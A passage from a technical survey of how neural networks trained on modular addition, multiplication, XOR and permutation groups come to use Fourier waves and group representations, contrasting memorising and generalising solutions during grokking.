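| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.56 |
| 3 | 5 | 1/8 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 1/64 | 0 |

The loss started at 6.56, so the first step removed about three quarters of it. The network learned the frequencies in the predicted order, and its output became a more accurate copy of the shifted template at each step. Its neurons formed groups, each with one frequency and different shifts, as in networks trained on one-hot inputs.

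Kunin and colleagues also state that a dormant neuron's match has no local maximum except at the strongest frequency. This can't be right if the template has several frequencies. If a neuron contains only frequency 3, replacing a small part ε of it with frequency 1 lowers the match at frequency 3 by an amount proportional to ε², but the gain at frequency 1 is proportional only to ε³. The total match therefore falls when ε is small, so frequency 3 is a local maximum even if frequency 1 is stronger.

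In the example, an aligned neuron ends up with frequency 3 instead of 1 if its frequency-3 component starts more than eight times as large as its frequency-1 component. The predicted order can still hold across a network, because neurons with frequency 1 become active much sooner. The two accounts of selection are connected because a frequency's growth depends on its strength in the task multiplied by its starting size in the neuron. With one-hot inputs the strengths are equal, so only the starting weights matter.

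Kunin and colleagues proved that the theory matches gradient descent in the limit of tiny starting weights, but only for a much simpler kind of linear network. For modular addition, they also assumed that all neurons in a group become active at the same moment. Simulations of the theory still closely followed the training runs.

### A neuron that keeps every frequency

Training does not always drive an active neuron to a single frequency, even though frequencies compete. Memana proved this in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, published in August 2026. The paper studies a network with one ReLU neuron, trained on the complete table without weight decay. It considers primes from 5 upwards, because smaller primes allow only one frequency.

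In the first counterexample, the neuron dies. Its two input weights for 0 are slightly positive, and all its other input weights are negative enough that only the pair (0, 0) activates it. The right answer for this pair is 0, but the neuron's output weight for 0 is negative, so activating it makes the right answer less likely. Training therefore reduces these two input weights. Once their sum reaches zero, ReLU outputs zero for every pair, all gradients are zero and the weights stop changing.

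The frozen weights have no dominant frequency. In each of the three lists, all entries are equal except the one for 0. Each list is therefore a constant plus a spike at 0, so all nonzero frequencies have equal power.

In the second counterexample, the neuron stays active and memorises one entry of the table. It again responds only to (0, 0), but its output weight favours the right answer, so training strengthens it without limit. As the input weights for 0 rise, pairs such as (0, 3) come close to activating the neuron too. The right answers for these pairs are not 0, so training holds the neuron's input for them at exactly the point where ReLU switches on. The loss for (0, 0) approaches zero, while the loss for every other pair stays at the level of a random guess. The weights again approach spikes with equal power at every frequency.

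Each case works for a whole region of starting weights, which random initialisation reaches with positive probability. An appendix, first drafted by the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, extends the result to ordinary gradient descent with a fixed step size and to smooth activation functions that are exactly zero for all negative inputs. It does not cover the Adam optimiser or functions such as softplus, which are positive everywhere.

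The paper refutes the claim that a single active ReLU neuron almost always ends with one frequency, but it does not show that exceptions are common. Both constructions start with exactly one active pair. If the starting weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, the chance of starting this way at p = 113 is less than one in 10²⁹. Other starting points might also produce exceptions, but Memana does not estimate how many.

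The results of He and colleagues also remain valid under their own assumptions. Their main theorems use squared activations, whose gradient is nonzero for negative inputs. They also assume small starting weights, which must be smaller in wider networks because each logit sums the outputs of all neurons.

Small weights rule out the memorising construction, whose proof requires the product of the active neuron's input and a gap between its output weights to exceed (p − 1)/e, or about 41 at p = 113. They don't rule out the dying neuron, because scaling all its weights down by the same factor leaves the conditions satisfied. But in a wide ReLU network, a dead neuron adds nothing to the logits, and the other neurons can still do the task. The margin theorem is also unaffected, because it doesn't cover single-neuron networks. It is still an open question whether a lone softplus neuron always settles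 on one frequency.

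## How memorising and generalising solutions differ in frequency

Memorised answers spread over every frequency, while the rule of addition needs only a few. Partway through training, a network often still relies on memorised answers as it starts to learn the rule. Researchers can use the difference in frequency to measure the two separately.

### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues turned their frequency removals into two measures that they could track throughout training. Both use the logits at a given moment and the key frequencies of the finished network:

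- Restricted loss is the loss after deleting everything from the logits except the constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies. It is low if the waves alone give the right answers.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after deleting only the key frequencies. It is low if the network can answer its training pairs without the waves. Unseen pairs would be no use here, because stored answers don't help with them.

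Suppose a network at p = 113 memorises 30% of the table by raising the right answer's logit by 10 on each of those pairs. Its training loss is about 0.005. Each of these spikes is spread across many frequencies, so deleting five frequencies lowers the right answer's logit by only about 0.3, and excluded loss (the training loss after the deletion) stays below 0.01. If the network relied only on waves at those five frequencies, the deletion would remove its entire signal, and excluded loss would be 4.73, the same as for random guessing.

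The same stored table shows why restricted loss is more reliable than restricted accuracy. Like the lookup table described earlier, it gets nearly every pair right, seen or unseen, if we keep only the five frequencies. But the right answer's logit is less than 0.3, and the loss is about 4.5, barely better than guessing. Nanda and colleagues also plot restricted accuracy, which rises before ordinary test accuracy during training, but stored answers alone could produce the earlier rise.

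### Three phases in the transformer

In the main run of Nanda and colleagues, which used 30% of the pairs, these measures divide training into three phases:

| Measure | Memorisation (epochs 0 to 1,400) | Circuit formation (1,400 to 9,400) | Cleanup (9,400 to 14,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excluded loss | Falls | Rises | Levels off |
| Restricted loss | Stays high | Starts to fall | Keeps falling |
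| Test loss | Stays high | Stays high | Drops suddenly |
| Gini coefficients of W_E and W_L | Nearly flat | Rise slowly | Rise sharply |

During memorisation, excluded loss falls along with training loss, so the network is fitting its training pairs without the key frequencies. Training and test loss then barely change for 8,000 epochs, while the five waves in the logits grow smoothly and the sum of squared weights falls. The circuit forms in this period, before test accuracy jumps. The spectrum becomes much sparser only in cleanup, so the Gini coefficient, which measures sparsity, is a late sign of the circuit.

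Test accuracy lags behind the circuit's development because the stored answers also affect the logits of unseen pairs. Suppose the waves make the right answer's logit 5 higher than any other on an unseen pair, and the stored answers add normally distributed noise to all 113 logits. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5, one of the 112 wrong answers usually ends up with the highest logit, and the network is right about 8% of the time. If the standard deviation falls to 1, the network is right about 99% of the time, even though the waves have not changed. A gradual decline in the noise can therefore cause a sudden jump in accuracy.

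The stored answers are already weakening during circuit formation, earlier than the name "cleanup" suggests. Excluded loss rises in this phase, which can happen only if the rest of the logits get worse at answering the training pairs. Excluded loss has levelled off by the start of cleanup, so what weight decay removes after that probably helps little on the training pairs but still disturbs the answers to unseen ones.

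Nanda and colleagues explain the switch by the size of the weights that each solution needs. A memorising solution needs more weight for every extra training pair, while the waves need the same amount for any number of pairs. Weight decay should therefore favour the waves once the training set is large enough, and their other runs fit this:

- At p = 113, networks with 10% or 20% of the pairs did not generalise within 40,000 epochs. Networks with 30% to 50% grokked, and networks with 60% or more generalised without a delay.
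- At p = 401, 30% of the table is about 48,000 pairs, and networks generalised immediately at all six weight decay settings.
- At p = 53, 30% of the table is only about 840 pairs. Networks never generalised at the usual weight decay of 1, but they grokked at 5.

### Three stages in a two-layer network

He and colleagues also divide grokking into three stages, but in their account the memorising network already contains much of the final solution. They trained their two-layer ReLU network at p = 23 on 75% of the pairs, with a weight decay of 2.

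In the first stage, the network memorises the training pairs and reaches about 70% accuracy on the test set without having learned the rule. It uses the same weights for both inputs, so it must give (3, 5) and (5, 3) the same answer, and it can answer an unseen pair correctly if the mirror image is in the training set. At p = 23, we would expect about 72% of test pairs (75% × 22/23) to have their mirror image in the training set. The network fails completely on the remaining test pairs.

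This symmetry also explains the order in which the network memorises pairs. It first fits the training pairs whose mirror images are also in the training set, while its accuracy on the other training pairs drops to zero. Test accuracy can rise to 70% only after the network learns these other pairs, because their mirror images are the easy test pairs.

Each neuron's spectrum is already changing during this stage. The average inverse participation ratio (IPR) rises considerably and the phases become roughly aligned. The frequencies in each neuron compete as described in the previous section. He and colleagues call the result a perturbed Fourier solution, with one dominant wave per neuron plus other frequencies that make the network fit an incomplete table.

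In the second stage, which lasts until about step 10,000, the dominant waves keep growing while weight decay removes the other frequencies, and test loss falls sharply. Weight decay then becomes the stronger force and slowly brings test accuracy close to 100%.

In both accounts, waves are present before the network generalises, and test loss falls as weight decay removes components that aren't part of those waves. Nanda and colleagues found that the memorising network does not use the key frequencies, but He and colleagues found that its neurons had already moved much of the way towards a single frequency each. The total size of the weights falls during circuit formation in the transformer, but is still growing in the second stage of the two-layer network.

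The disagreement comes partly from the measures. The IPR scores each neuron separately, while the Gini coefficient of a whole matrix would miss the single-frequency neurons in a network that uses all 11 frequencies. Doshi and colleagues (p = 97) and Manning-Coe and colleagues (p = 113) also found an early rise in average IPR in two-layer networks. The amount of data may matter too, since 75% of the table gives a much stronger signal of the rule than 30%. Tracking the IPR of individual neurons in the transformer would show whether its memorising phase is free of waves.

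### Sorting neurons with wrong labels

When the training labels are all correct, a stored answer and the rule agree on every training pair, so the network's answers on those pairs do not show which one it is using. When a label is wrong, the stored answer differs from the rule's. Doshi and colleagues trained two-layer networks of 500 neurons with squared activations on half of the table at p = 97, after replacing 35% of the training labels with random ones.

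Without any regularisation, a network learned nearly all of the training labels, including the wrong ones, and still answered nearly all test pairs correctly. The IPRs of its neurons formed two clusters, one low and one high. Doshi and colleagues tested what each cluster did by deleting neurons one at a time:

| Deleted first | Accuracy on wrong labels | Accuracy on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons with the lowest IPR | Falls | Stays high |
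| Neurons with the highest IPR | Stays high | Falls |

They concluded that the network had assigned memorising and generalising to separate groups of neurons.

Regularisation removed low-IPR neurons or reduced their effect. With a weight decay of 15, the network first learned all the training labels and then stopped fitting the wrong ones. Its training accuracy dropped to about 65% because it gave the true answer on the mislabelled pairs, while its test accuracy stayed at 100%. Few low-IPR neurons remained. Dropout had a similar effect. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's activation by a learned factor, kept the low-IPR neurons but scaled down their activations. At a weight decay of 20, the network generalised and then lost what it had learned as its weights shrank towards zero.

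### Both solutions in one neuron

The division between neurons is less clean in other networks. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, trained two-layer ReLU networks on half of the table at p = 113 and gave up to 80% of the training pairs a wrong label. At 80%, only a tenth of the whole table has a correct label in the training set. They then split each trained network into two:

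1. Find the strongest frequency in a neuron's output weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in the neuron's three lists of weights, and do the same for every neuron. This gives the first network.
3. Put all the remaining frequencies into a second network.

Even when 80% of the labels were wrong, the first network answered nearly all unseen pairs correctly, although the wrong labels heavily distorted the original network's answers. The second network kept most of the wrong labels and hardly generalised. Deleting whole neurons with a low IPR helped far less, especially when many labels were wrong. The same neurons must therefore take part in both the memorising and generalising solutions, with the rule in their dominant wave and the stored answers in their other frequencies.

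This limits the conclusion of Doshi and colleagues but doesn't refute it. Deleting neurons did work in their networks, which used squared activations, a squared-error loss and fewer wrong labels.

The splitting method relies on knowing that waves solve the task, so it could assemble a rule that the original network never computed, much as a frequency filter can make a lookup table generalise. Two further results from Liu and Lu make this less likely. First, the dominant waves had the phase alignment that the exact solution requires. Second, in a test that doesn't involve frequencies, they replaced ReLU(x) with ReLU(−x) after training. Accuracy on unseen pairs stayed the same or improved, while accuracy on the wrong labels fell. The replacement flips the sign of ReLU's x/2 term and keeps its |x|/2 term. The rule depends mainly on the |x|/2 term, while the stored answers depend on both.

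### Which labels make sparse neurons grow

Wang and colleagues traced the growth of sparse neurons to the correct labels. In their network with 2,000 hidden neurons, where a few single-frequency neurons grow while most others shrink, 10% of the training pairs had random labels. Let θ be the list of all of a neuron's weights, L the loss, η the learning rate and λ the weight decay. The neuron's length then changes according to

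½ d‖θ‖²/dt = −η ⟨θ, ∇L⟩ − λ‖θ‖²

The first term is the drive from the loss, and the second is the shrinkage from weight decay. The drive is a sum over training pairs, so one can calculate the contributions from correct and random labels separately.

Wang and colleagues measured what drove the growth of the 100 neurons with the sparsest spectra and the 100 with the least sparse. Almost all of the drive for the sparse neurons came from correctly labelled pairs. Their theory predicts this for small weights, because correct labels all push towards the same shift structure, while random labels push in unrelated directions and cancel on average. With 10% random labels, the average gradient is therefore 0.9 times the gradient for clean data.

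With weight decay of 0.0001, the network generalised and still reproduced the wrong labels in its training data, but at 0.0005 it generalised and no longer reproduced them. Without weight decay it did not generalise, whereas Doshi and colleagues' unregularised networks did. The two studies used different activation functions and losses, so wrong labels alone do not determine whether a network needs weight decay to generalise.

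Although wrong labels contribute little to sparse neurons, networks fit them slightly faster than correct ones at the start of training. Liu and Lu found this with several optimisers, and Wang and colleagues explain it by counting training pairs that share both an input number and a label, as (3, 5) and (3, 9) would if both had the label 8. Early in training, fitting one of these pairs helps the network fit the other. Two correctly labelled pairs that share an input number never share a label, because 3 + b has a different answer for every b. A pair with a random label can share that label with any other pair that has an input number in common with it. With the complete table at p = 113 and 10% random labels, a mislabelled pair has an average of 1.98 matches of this kind, and a correctly labelled pair has 0.20. A network's early progress on the training set is therefore a poor sign of whether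 it is learning the rule.

### Changing the penalty on the weights

If weight decay drives the change from memorised answers to sinusoids, removing or replacing it should alter the spectrum. When Nanda and colleagues trained their transformer without weight decay, excluded loss never rose, which suggests that the Fourier circuit did not form. The direct cause may be the rounding errors that Prieto and colleagues identified, rather than the lack of weight decay itself.

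Networks can grok with dropout instead of weight decay, but Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking with an L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the weights rather than their squares. They speculate that an L1 penalty encourages networks to use few weights, while representing a wave takes many.

The size of this effect is easy to calculate for one list of 113 weights. Take a wave and a spike of the same length, so that their squares both add up to 1:

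| Penalty | Wave | Spike |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares (weight decay) | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of absolute values (L1) | 9.6 | 1 |
| L1 on the sine and cosine coefficients | 1 to 1.4 | 9.6 |

The last row assumes a spike at any position except 0, and the value for the wave depends on its phase. Weight decay can favour waves over spikes only indirectly, because waves achieve more for a given length. An L1 penalty on the weights strongly favours the spike, which is consistent with the failure to grok. But the experiment tested only penalty strengths of 1, 10 and 100, and a weaker penalty might not prevent grokking.

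The last row suggests that an L1 penalty should help if it applies to the Fourier coefficients instead. Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani tried this in *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models* (2026), penalising the Fourier coefficients of the embedding matrix and of the final matrix that produces the logits. Their networks had no delay and trained up to three times faster. The penalty uses a transform already known to suit the task, so the result doesn't show what training would find unaided. But it supports the idea that much of the delay is time spent reaching a sparse spectrum.

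The effect of weight decay strength on the speed of grokking is less clear, because the appendix of Nanda and colleagues' paper is inconsistent. They write in both the text and a figure caption that weaker weight decay makes grokking slower. But the times they give in the text are about 3,000 epochs at a weight decay of 0.3, 5,000 to 10,000 at 1 and 20,000 at 3, which would mean that weaker weight decay makes it faster. The first and last numbers are probably swapped, since they also report slower grokking with less weight decay in the main text, and their networks at p = 53 generalised only after they increased weight decay.

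### Learning without a delay

A network can develop a sparse spectrum without memorising first. Manning-Coe and colleagues compared grokking with steady learning, in which test accuracy rises soon after training accuracy. In both cases they used 70% of the pairs at p = 113, with the same two-layer ReLU design and weight decay, and changed only the scale of the starting weights. Multiplying the usual starting weights by more than about 0.4 led to grokking, and smaller multipliers led to steady learning.

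The mean IPRs given earlier were 0.53 after steady learning and 0.43 after grokking. This suggests that the steadily trained neurons were, if anything, closer to pure waves, and that the long delay in grokking did not produce a cleaner solution.

The two kinds of network differed more in how many of their weights they needed. Manning-Coe and colleagues deleted the smallest weights in each layer and measured how quickly test accuracy fell. It fell more slowly in steadily trained networks, and those with smaller starting weights could have more of their weights deleted. Grokked networks showed no such trend. The advantage disappeared when the researchers raised the batch size from 64 to 200, so it is not a general property of steady learning.

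When Manning-Coe and colleagues used ten times as much weight decay and small starting weights, they could delete 95% of the weights with a 5% drop in accuracy. The mean inverse participation ratio in these networks was lower by a factor of almost ten, which they interpret as a breakdown of the wave solution. The mean could also be lower because most neurons had shrunk almost to zero. It counts every neuron equally, so their noisy spectra would pull it down even if the few working neurons were still clean waves.

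### Forecasting the jump

Restricted and excluded loss can't predict grokking in their current form, because calculating them requires the key frequencies of the finished network. They can be used to measure a run's hidden progress only after the run has ended.

Nanda and colleagues describe a variant that avoids this problem. At each point in training, it computes excluded loss 56 times, removing a different frequency each time, and takes the highest value. If this maximum rises while test accuracy is still flat, the network has begun to depend on at least one wave. They report that the variant's curves look broadly similar to those of ordinary excluded loss, but they do not show them. The mean IPR of the neurons can also be computed without knowing the key frequencies, and it rises during the plateau before grokking in the networks of Manning-Coe and colleagues.

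These measures can show that a jump in test performance is coming, but not when. Nanda and colleagues ran their main setup five times, changing only the random starting weights. Memorisation always ended at about 1,400 epochs, but the later phases came at different times. The researchers say they have no theory of the threshold at which test loss drops. The mean IPR has no value that marks the jump either, since it keeps rising long after accuracy has levelled off and also rises in networks that learn steadily.

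A measure based only on the weights can also give a false warning of a jump in accuracy on unseen pairs. The networks that Liu and Lu trained with 80% wrong labels had well-aligned waves in their weights, but their answers to unseen pairs were still poor after 200,000 epochs because they also had to fit the wrong labels.

All of these measures also require knowing to look for waves, and on another task even the right feature may not show in advance that a network will generalise. Manning-Coe and colleagues trained networks to tell ordered from disordered snapshots of a simulated magnet, and found that the neurons of the finished networks tracked the snapshot's energy. These networks also grokked, but the link between their neurons and the energy did not strengthen during the plateau.

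## Other operations, and choosing the right transform

The ordinary Fourier transform shows no key frequencies in networks that multiply. When Furuta and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to multiply modulo 97, the embedding matrix and the neuron-logit map used all 48 frequencies about equally, with larger cosine terms than sine terms. These networks also generalised. Their spectrum is flat because the transform takes the numbers in an order that doesn't suit multiplication, and it has peaks again when the numbers are taken in a different order.

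### Turning multiplication into addition

Leave out 0, since any product with 0 is 0. For every prime p there is a number g, called a generator, whose powers run through all the numbers from 1 to p − 1. Each of these numbers is therefore g^α for exactly one exponent α from 0 to p − 2, and this exponent is its discrete logarithm. Multiplying two numbers adds their exponents:

g^α × g^β = g^(α + β)

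Since g^(p − 1) = 1, the exponents add modulo p − 1. The multiplication table is therefore an addition table modulo p − 1 with different labels.

At p = 7, the number 3 is a generator, because its powers are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5 before they repeat.

| Number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Wave of frequency 3 in the logarithm | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |

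We can multiply 4 by 5 modulo 7 by adding their logarithms, which are also 4 and 5. The sum is 9, which leaves remainder 3 after division by 6, and 3 is the logarithm of 6. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, because 20 leaves remainder 6 after division by 7.

The waves suited to multiplication modulo p are the multiplicative characters, e^(2πikα/(p − 1)), where α is the discrete logarithm of the input. We can look for them by sorting a list of weights by the logarithms of their inputs and applying the usual Fourier transform with length p − 1.

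The last row of the table is one of these waves. Sorted by logarithm, it alternates between 1 and −1, and its transform has a single peak. In numerical order, with a 0 added at position 0, it has an amplitude of 0.76 at all three ordinary frequencies. By a classical result about Gauss sums, for every prime p, each multiplicative character except the constant one has an ordinary transform of size √p at every nonzero frequency. A network that uses a single multiplicative frequency, with equal sine and cosine parts, therefore has a flat ordinary spectrum.

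The same mathematics may explain the cosine bias. A multiplicative wave with an even frequency has the same value at a and −a, so it contains only ordinary cosines, while one with an odd frequency contains only sines. A network that relies mostly on even frequencies would therefore show a cosine bias. A distinctive embedding for 0 would add to this bias, because a spike at position 0 has no sine terms.

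### The sparse spectrum of multiplication

Nguyen trained Nanda and colleagues' transformer on multiplication modulo 113, using 30% of the pairs of numbers from 1 to 112. The network memorised its training pairs by about epoch 500 and grokked between epochs 9,000 and 14,000. The table compares the two orders, with g = 3.

| Measure | Numerical order | Logarithm order |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient of W_E | 0.071 | 0.579 |
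| Effective number of frequencies | 52.7 | 4.1 |
| Neurons with over 85% of their power at one frequency | 0 of 512 | 496 of 512 |

The coefficient of 0.579 is in the range that Nanda and colleagues found for addition networks with weight decay. The comparison is slightly flawed because the transform in numerical order uses waves with a period of 112 instead of 113. This would blur a true peak by at most half a frequency, too little to hide four peaks.

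The key frequencies were 2, 8, 47 and 56. Unlike the frequencies for addition modulo a prime, these are not interchangeable, because 112 is not prime. Going from a number to its negative adds 56 to its logarithm, which shifts every even frequency by a whole number of turns. Only frequency 47 therefore distinguishes an answer from its negative. Frequency 56 alternates between 1 and −1, so it shows whether a number is a perfect square modulo 113. If the network works as Nguyen describes, removing frequency 47 should cut accuracy to about half. The paper does not include this ablation, so its evidence is the spectra and the activation patterns, which form diagonal stripes in logarithm order.

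Nguyen found the same kind of spectrum at ten primes from 59 to 113, with four to seven key frequencies each. At p = 113, about 80% of random initializations produced it. Nguyen calls the mechanism universal but does not describe what the other 20% of networks learned.

There are 48 possible generators at p = 113. Changing the generator renumbers the frequencies but leaves the number of peaks and their heights unchanged, so the label "frequency 47" is meaningful only for the generator g = 3.

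*Grokking Modular Polynomials* had already used the discrete logarithm in hand-built weights for multiplication. An earlier experiment by Furuta and colleagues also fits this account. They trained a transformer on one task, froze everything except the embedding and output matrices, and retrained those two on another task. Frozen weights learned on addition sped up learning multiplication, and vice versa. Freezing only the embedding and retraining the rest hindered learning in both directions. One would expect both results if the two tasks add angles in the same way but need different lookup tables.

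### Subtraction and longer sums

Subtraction needs no new transform, because a − b is a + (−b), and replacing b with −b only flips the sign of the sine. Furuta and colleagues found sparse embeddings for subtraction, and using frozen embeddings from addition sped up learning. The neuron-logit map was less regular than for addition and biased towards cosines.

A transformer trained on subtraction and then frozen did not help with any task, including subtraction itself. The researchers suggest that subtraction may use quite a different algorithm from addition. But the test can't show this, because the frozen network failed even on its own task, and retraining the lookup tables around it may be hard. Their transformers also lack position vectors, so they can distinguish a from b only because the answer is read at b's position. That distinction matters for subtraction but not for addition.

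Sums of more than two inputs also keep the ordinary waves, because χ_k(a + b + c) = χ_k(a) χ_k(b) χ_k(c). What changes is the nonlinearity that the network needs. In a two-layer network with squared activations, each term of a logit involves at most two of the three inputs. Averaged over all triples, the right answer then scores exactly the same as the average candidate, so it can't lead every time. Cubing the sum solves this:

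(cos α + cos β + cos γ)³ contains 6 cos α cos β cos γ, which contains (3/2) cos(α + β + γ)

With r inputs, the r-th power contains the required wave with height r!/2^(r − 1). Phase alignment also extends to r inputs, so each neuron's output shift is the sum of its r input shifts.

### Polynomials

Furuta and colleagues also trained transformers on polynomials modulo 97. Many of these become additions if one relabels the inputs or the answers, and the relabelling accounts for the spectra they found:

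| Task | Relabelling | Spectrum in numerical order |
|---|---|---|
| a² + b² | Replace each input by its square | W_E uses all frequencies, mostly cosines; W_L is sparse |
| a² − b | Replace only a by its square | W_E mixes sparse peaks with a cosine bias; W_L is sparse |
| ab + a + b | Write it as (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1 and take logarithms | All frequencies, including sines |
| (a + b)² and (a + b)³ | Add first, then relabel the sum | W_E is sparse; W_L resembles multiplication |

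For a² + b², the network needs waves in a², such as cos(2πka²/p). With the values of a in numerical order, the Fourier transform of these waves spreads over all frequencies and contains only cosines, because a and −a have the same square. The researchers reported cosines here, which suggests that the swapped labels in their example code did not affect their plots.

The same argument explains why, in their results for aⁿ + bⁿ, the Fourier Coefficient Ratio fell further when n was even. This ratio is low when sines or cosines dominate. An even power has the same value at a and −a, so its waves contain only cosines, while an odd power changes sign, so its waves contain both sines and cosines.

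Three other polynomials were much harder. The transformers needed 80% of the pairs to learn a² + ab + b² and 90% to learn a³ + ab, and they never learned a³ + ab² + b. Furuta and colleagues attribute the difference to factorisation, because (a + b)² was easy and a² + ab + b² was not, but a² + ab + b² also factorises modulo 97, as (a − 35b)(a − 61b). The number of steps may explain the difference better. All the tasks in the table need one addition between relabellings, whereas this product needs two different sums and then a multiplication, so probably no single reordering of the inputs would give it a sparse spectrum.

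Even for the basic operations, networks don't need a sparse embedding. They also grokked addition, subtraction and multiplication with frozen random embeddings, which would show no structure however the numbers were ordered.

### Deriving the transform from the data

For the tasks so far, someone who knows the algebra can choose the transform. Wang and colleagues instead derived the transform from the training data. They tested the method on XOR, which gives a 1 wherever the binary digits of two numbers differ and a 0 elsewhere. 5 XOR 3 is 6, because 101 and 011 differ in the first two digits, giving 110.

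For addition, fixing a and looking at how the answer depends on b gives a matrix that shifts lists. For XOR on the numbers 0 to 63, it gives a matrix that swaps entries in pairs. These matrices also commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors, which form the Hadamard basis. There are 64 patterns, and pattern k is

H_k(x) = (−1)^(number of positions where k and x both have the digit 1)

They have the same property as waves under addition:

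H_k(a XOR b) = H_k(a) H_k(b)

For k = 4 (100 in binary), H_4(5) = −1 and H_4(3) = 1, and their product, −1, equals H_4(6). Most of these patterns are square waves or products of square waves, which spread over several frequencies in an ordinary Fourier transform.

Wang and colleagues predicted that a trained network's weights would become sparse in this basis. During training, some neurons came to have more than 70% of their power on one pattern, which was the same in all three lists of weights. These neurons were also the ones that grew. This is a strong test of the prediction because the researchers derived the basis without using the trained weights.

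### When the order of the inputs matters

Addition, multiplication without 0, and XOR each form a group, which is a set with an operation that is associative, has an element that changes nothing, and lets every element be undone. The order of the inputs doesn't affect the result in these three groups, but it does in S5, the group of all 120 reorderings of five objects. For example, swapping the first two objects and then moving every object one place along gives a different result from doing the move first.

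No set of single-number waves can describe such a group fully, because numbers give the same product in either order. Matrices do not, so they take the place of waves. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that

ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab)

where ab means a combined with b. It is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all of its matrices into smaller blocks. For addition modulo p, the irreducible representation of frequency k consists of the rotations through 2πka/p. Their entries are the familiar cosines and sines, so a frequency is a special case of an irreducible representation.

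S5 has seven irreducible representations, with matrices of size 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. The squares of these sizes add up to 120, so the transform of a list of 120 weights has 120 coefficients in seven blocks. The spectrum gives the power in each block. Identifying a single block describes the weights less precisely than identifying a single frequency, because a block of size 4 has 16 adjustable coefficients.

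### Multiplying matrices or recognising sets

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks use these matrices directly. In the proposed algorithm, the network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them with its hidden neurons, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c)⁻¹. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition the trace is 2 cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p), so the Clock algorithm is a special case.

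Chughtai and colleagues' main network had 128 hidden neurons and learned S5, the group of reorderings of five items, using two representations. The sign representation is 1 or −1 depending on whether a reordering takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard representation uses 4 × 4 matrices. Traces from these two explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits, and keeping only that part of the logits lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the standard representation of the product ab from the hidden neurons, the loss rose from 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.55, which is worse than guessing.

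They found similar results for seven groups, in transformers as well as simpler networks. The choice of representations varied with the random initialization, much as the key frequencies do for addition. Their account was weakest on the multiplication itself. The standard representation of ab explained only 11% of the variance in the activations of the relevant neurons, while the representations of a and b alone explained 77%. They also did not work out how ReLU would multiply 4 × 4 matrices.

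In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) studied the same task and found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for the sign representation, whose matrices are single numbers. They found that each neuron's weights take only a few distinct values. Elements that share a value form a coset, which is a shifted copy of a subgroup (a smaller group inside the larger one). For example, all reorderings that move the object in position 1 to position 5 form a coset.

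A neuron can detect that coset without multiplying matrices:

1. Give each position j a number v_j, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4.
2. If the first reordering moves the object in position 1 to position j, the neuron receives −v_j.
3. If the second reordering moves the object in position i to position 5, the neuron receives v_i.
4. The sum v_i − v_j is zero exactly when i = j, which is when the combined reordering moves the object from position 1 to position 5.

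A nonzero sum rules out the coset, but ReLU passes only positive sums, so a second neuron with opposite signs detects the negative ones. There are 25 cosets of this kind, one for each pair of positions, and knowing which of them contain a reordering is enough to identify it.

Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the group of reorderings of six objects. To identify each neuron's subgroup, they tried all 156 subgroups of S5 and all 1,455 of S6. They scored each candidate by summing the variance of the neuron's weights within each coset and dividing by the total variance. More than 99.2% of neurons scored below 1, and most scored below 10⁻⁶.

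If their account is right and the neurons only need to detect whether the sum is zero, the absolute value should work even better than ReLU. Replacing ReLU with |x| after training kept accuracy at 100% and lowered the average loss from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³. Flipping the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0%, while flipping both had no effect.

"Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets" argues that most of the earlier evidence fits a coset-based algorithm equally well. A network that counts how many cosets ab and c share will also have logits that correlate with the traces of the representation matrices.

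### One description of both patterns

Wu and colleagues found that both groups had correctly described the individual neurons but not how the neurons work together. Their explanation uses a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation only rearrange. For the standard representation of S5, the smallest such set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Apart from scale, each neuron's weights for the first and second input are

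bᵀρ(x)a and −aᵀρ(y)b′

where b and b′ are two of the five vectors and a is a fixed direction. Multiplying by ρ(x) only exchanges the five vectors, so each list of weights has at most five values. The values v_j in the coset example are the lengths of the five vectors along a. They add up to zero because the vectors do.

Because of that zero sum, being constant on cosets is not enough to describe the trained neurons. A list that is constant on cosets usually has a nonzero average, which belongs to a separate representation, but the trained neurons contained only one representation. Wu and colleagues proved that a list has the neurons' form exactly when it is constant on cosets and belongs to a single representation.

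A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of vectors, so the standard representation, with five vectors, needs 25 neurons. S5 has another representation with 4 × 4 matrices, but its smallest set has ten vectors, so it needs 100 neurons. This explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than the other one of the same size, a question Chughtai and colleagues had left open.

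The formal proofs based on this explanation worked for only about half of the networks. In some of the others, the direction a varied between neurons, and those networks had higher loss and larger weights. The dispute over what single neurons contain is therefore largely settled, but the full circuit is known for only some of the networks.

Later theory supports part of this picture. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* analyzes two-layer networks with squared activations, trained on the complete table. Under its simplified training equations, every neuron ends with a single irreducible representation (plus its complex conjugate) with probability 1. The neuron's coefficient matrix for that representation also falls to rank one, so its weights have the form aᵀρ(x)b. The theorem doesn't require b to come from a small set of vectors, so it predicts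 single representations but not cosets.

### The risk of searching for a sparse basis

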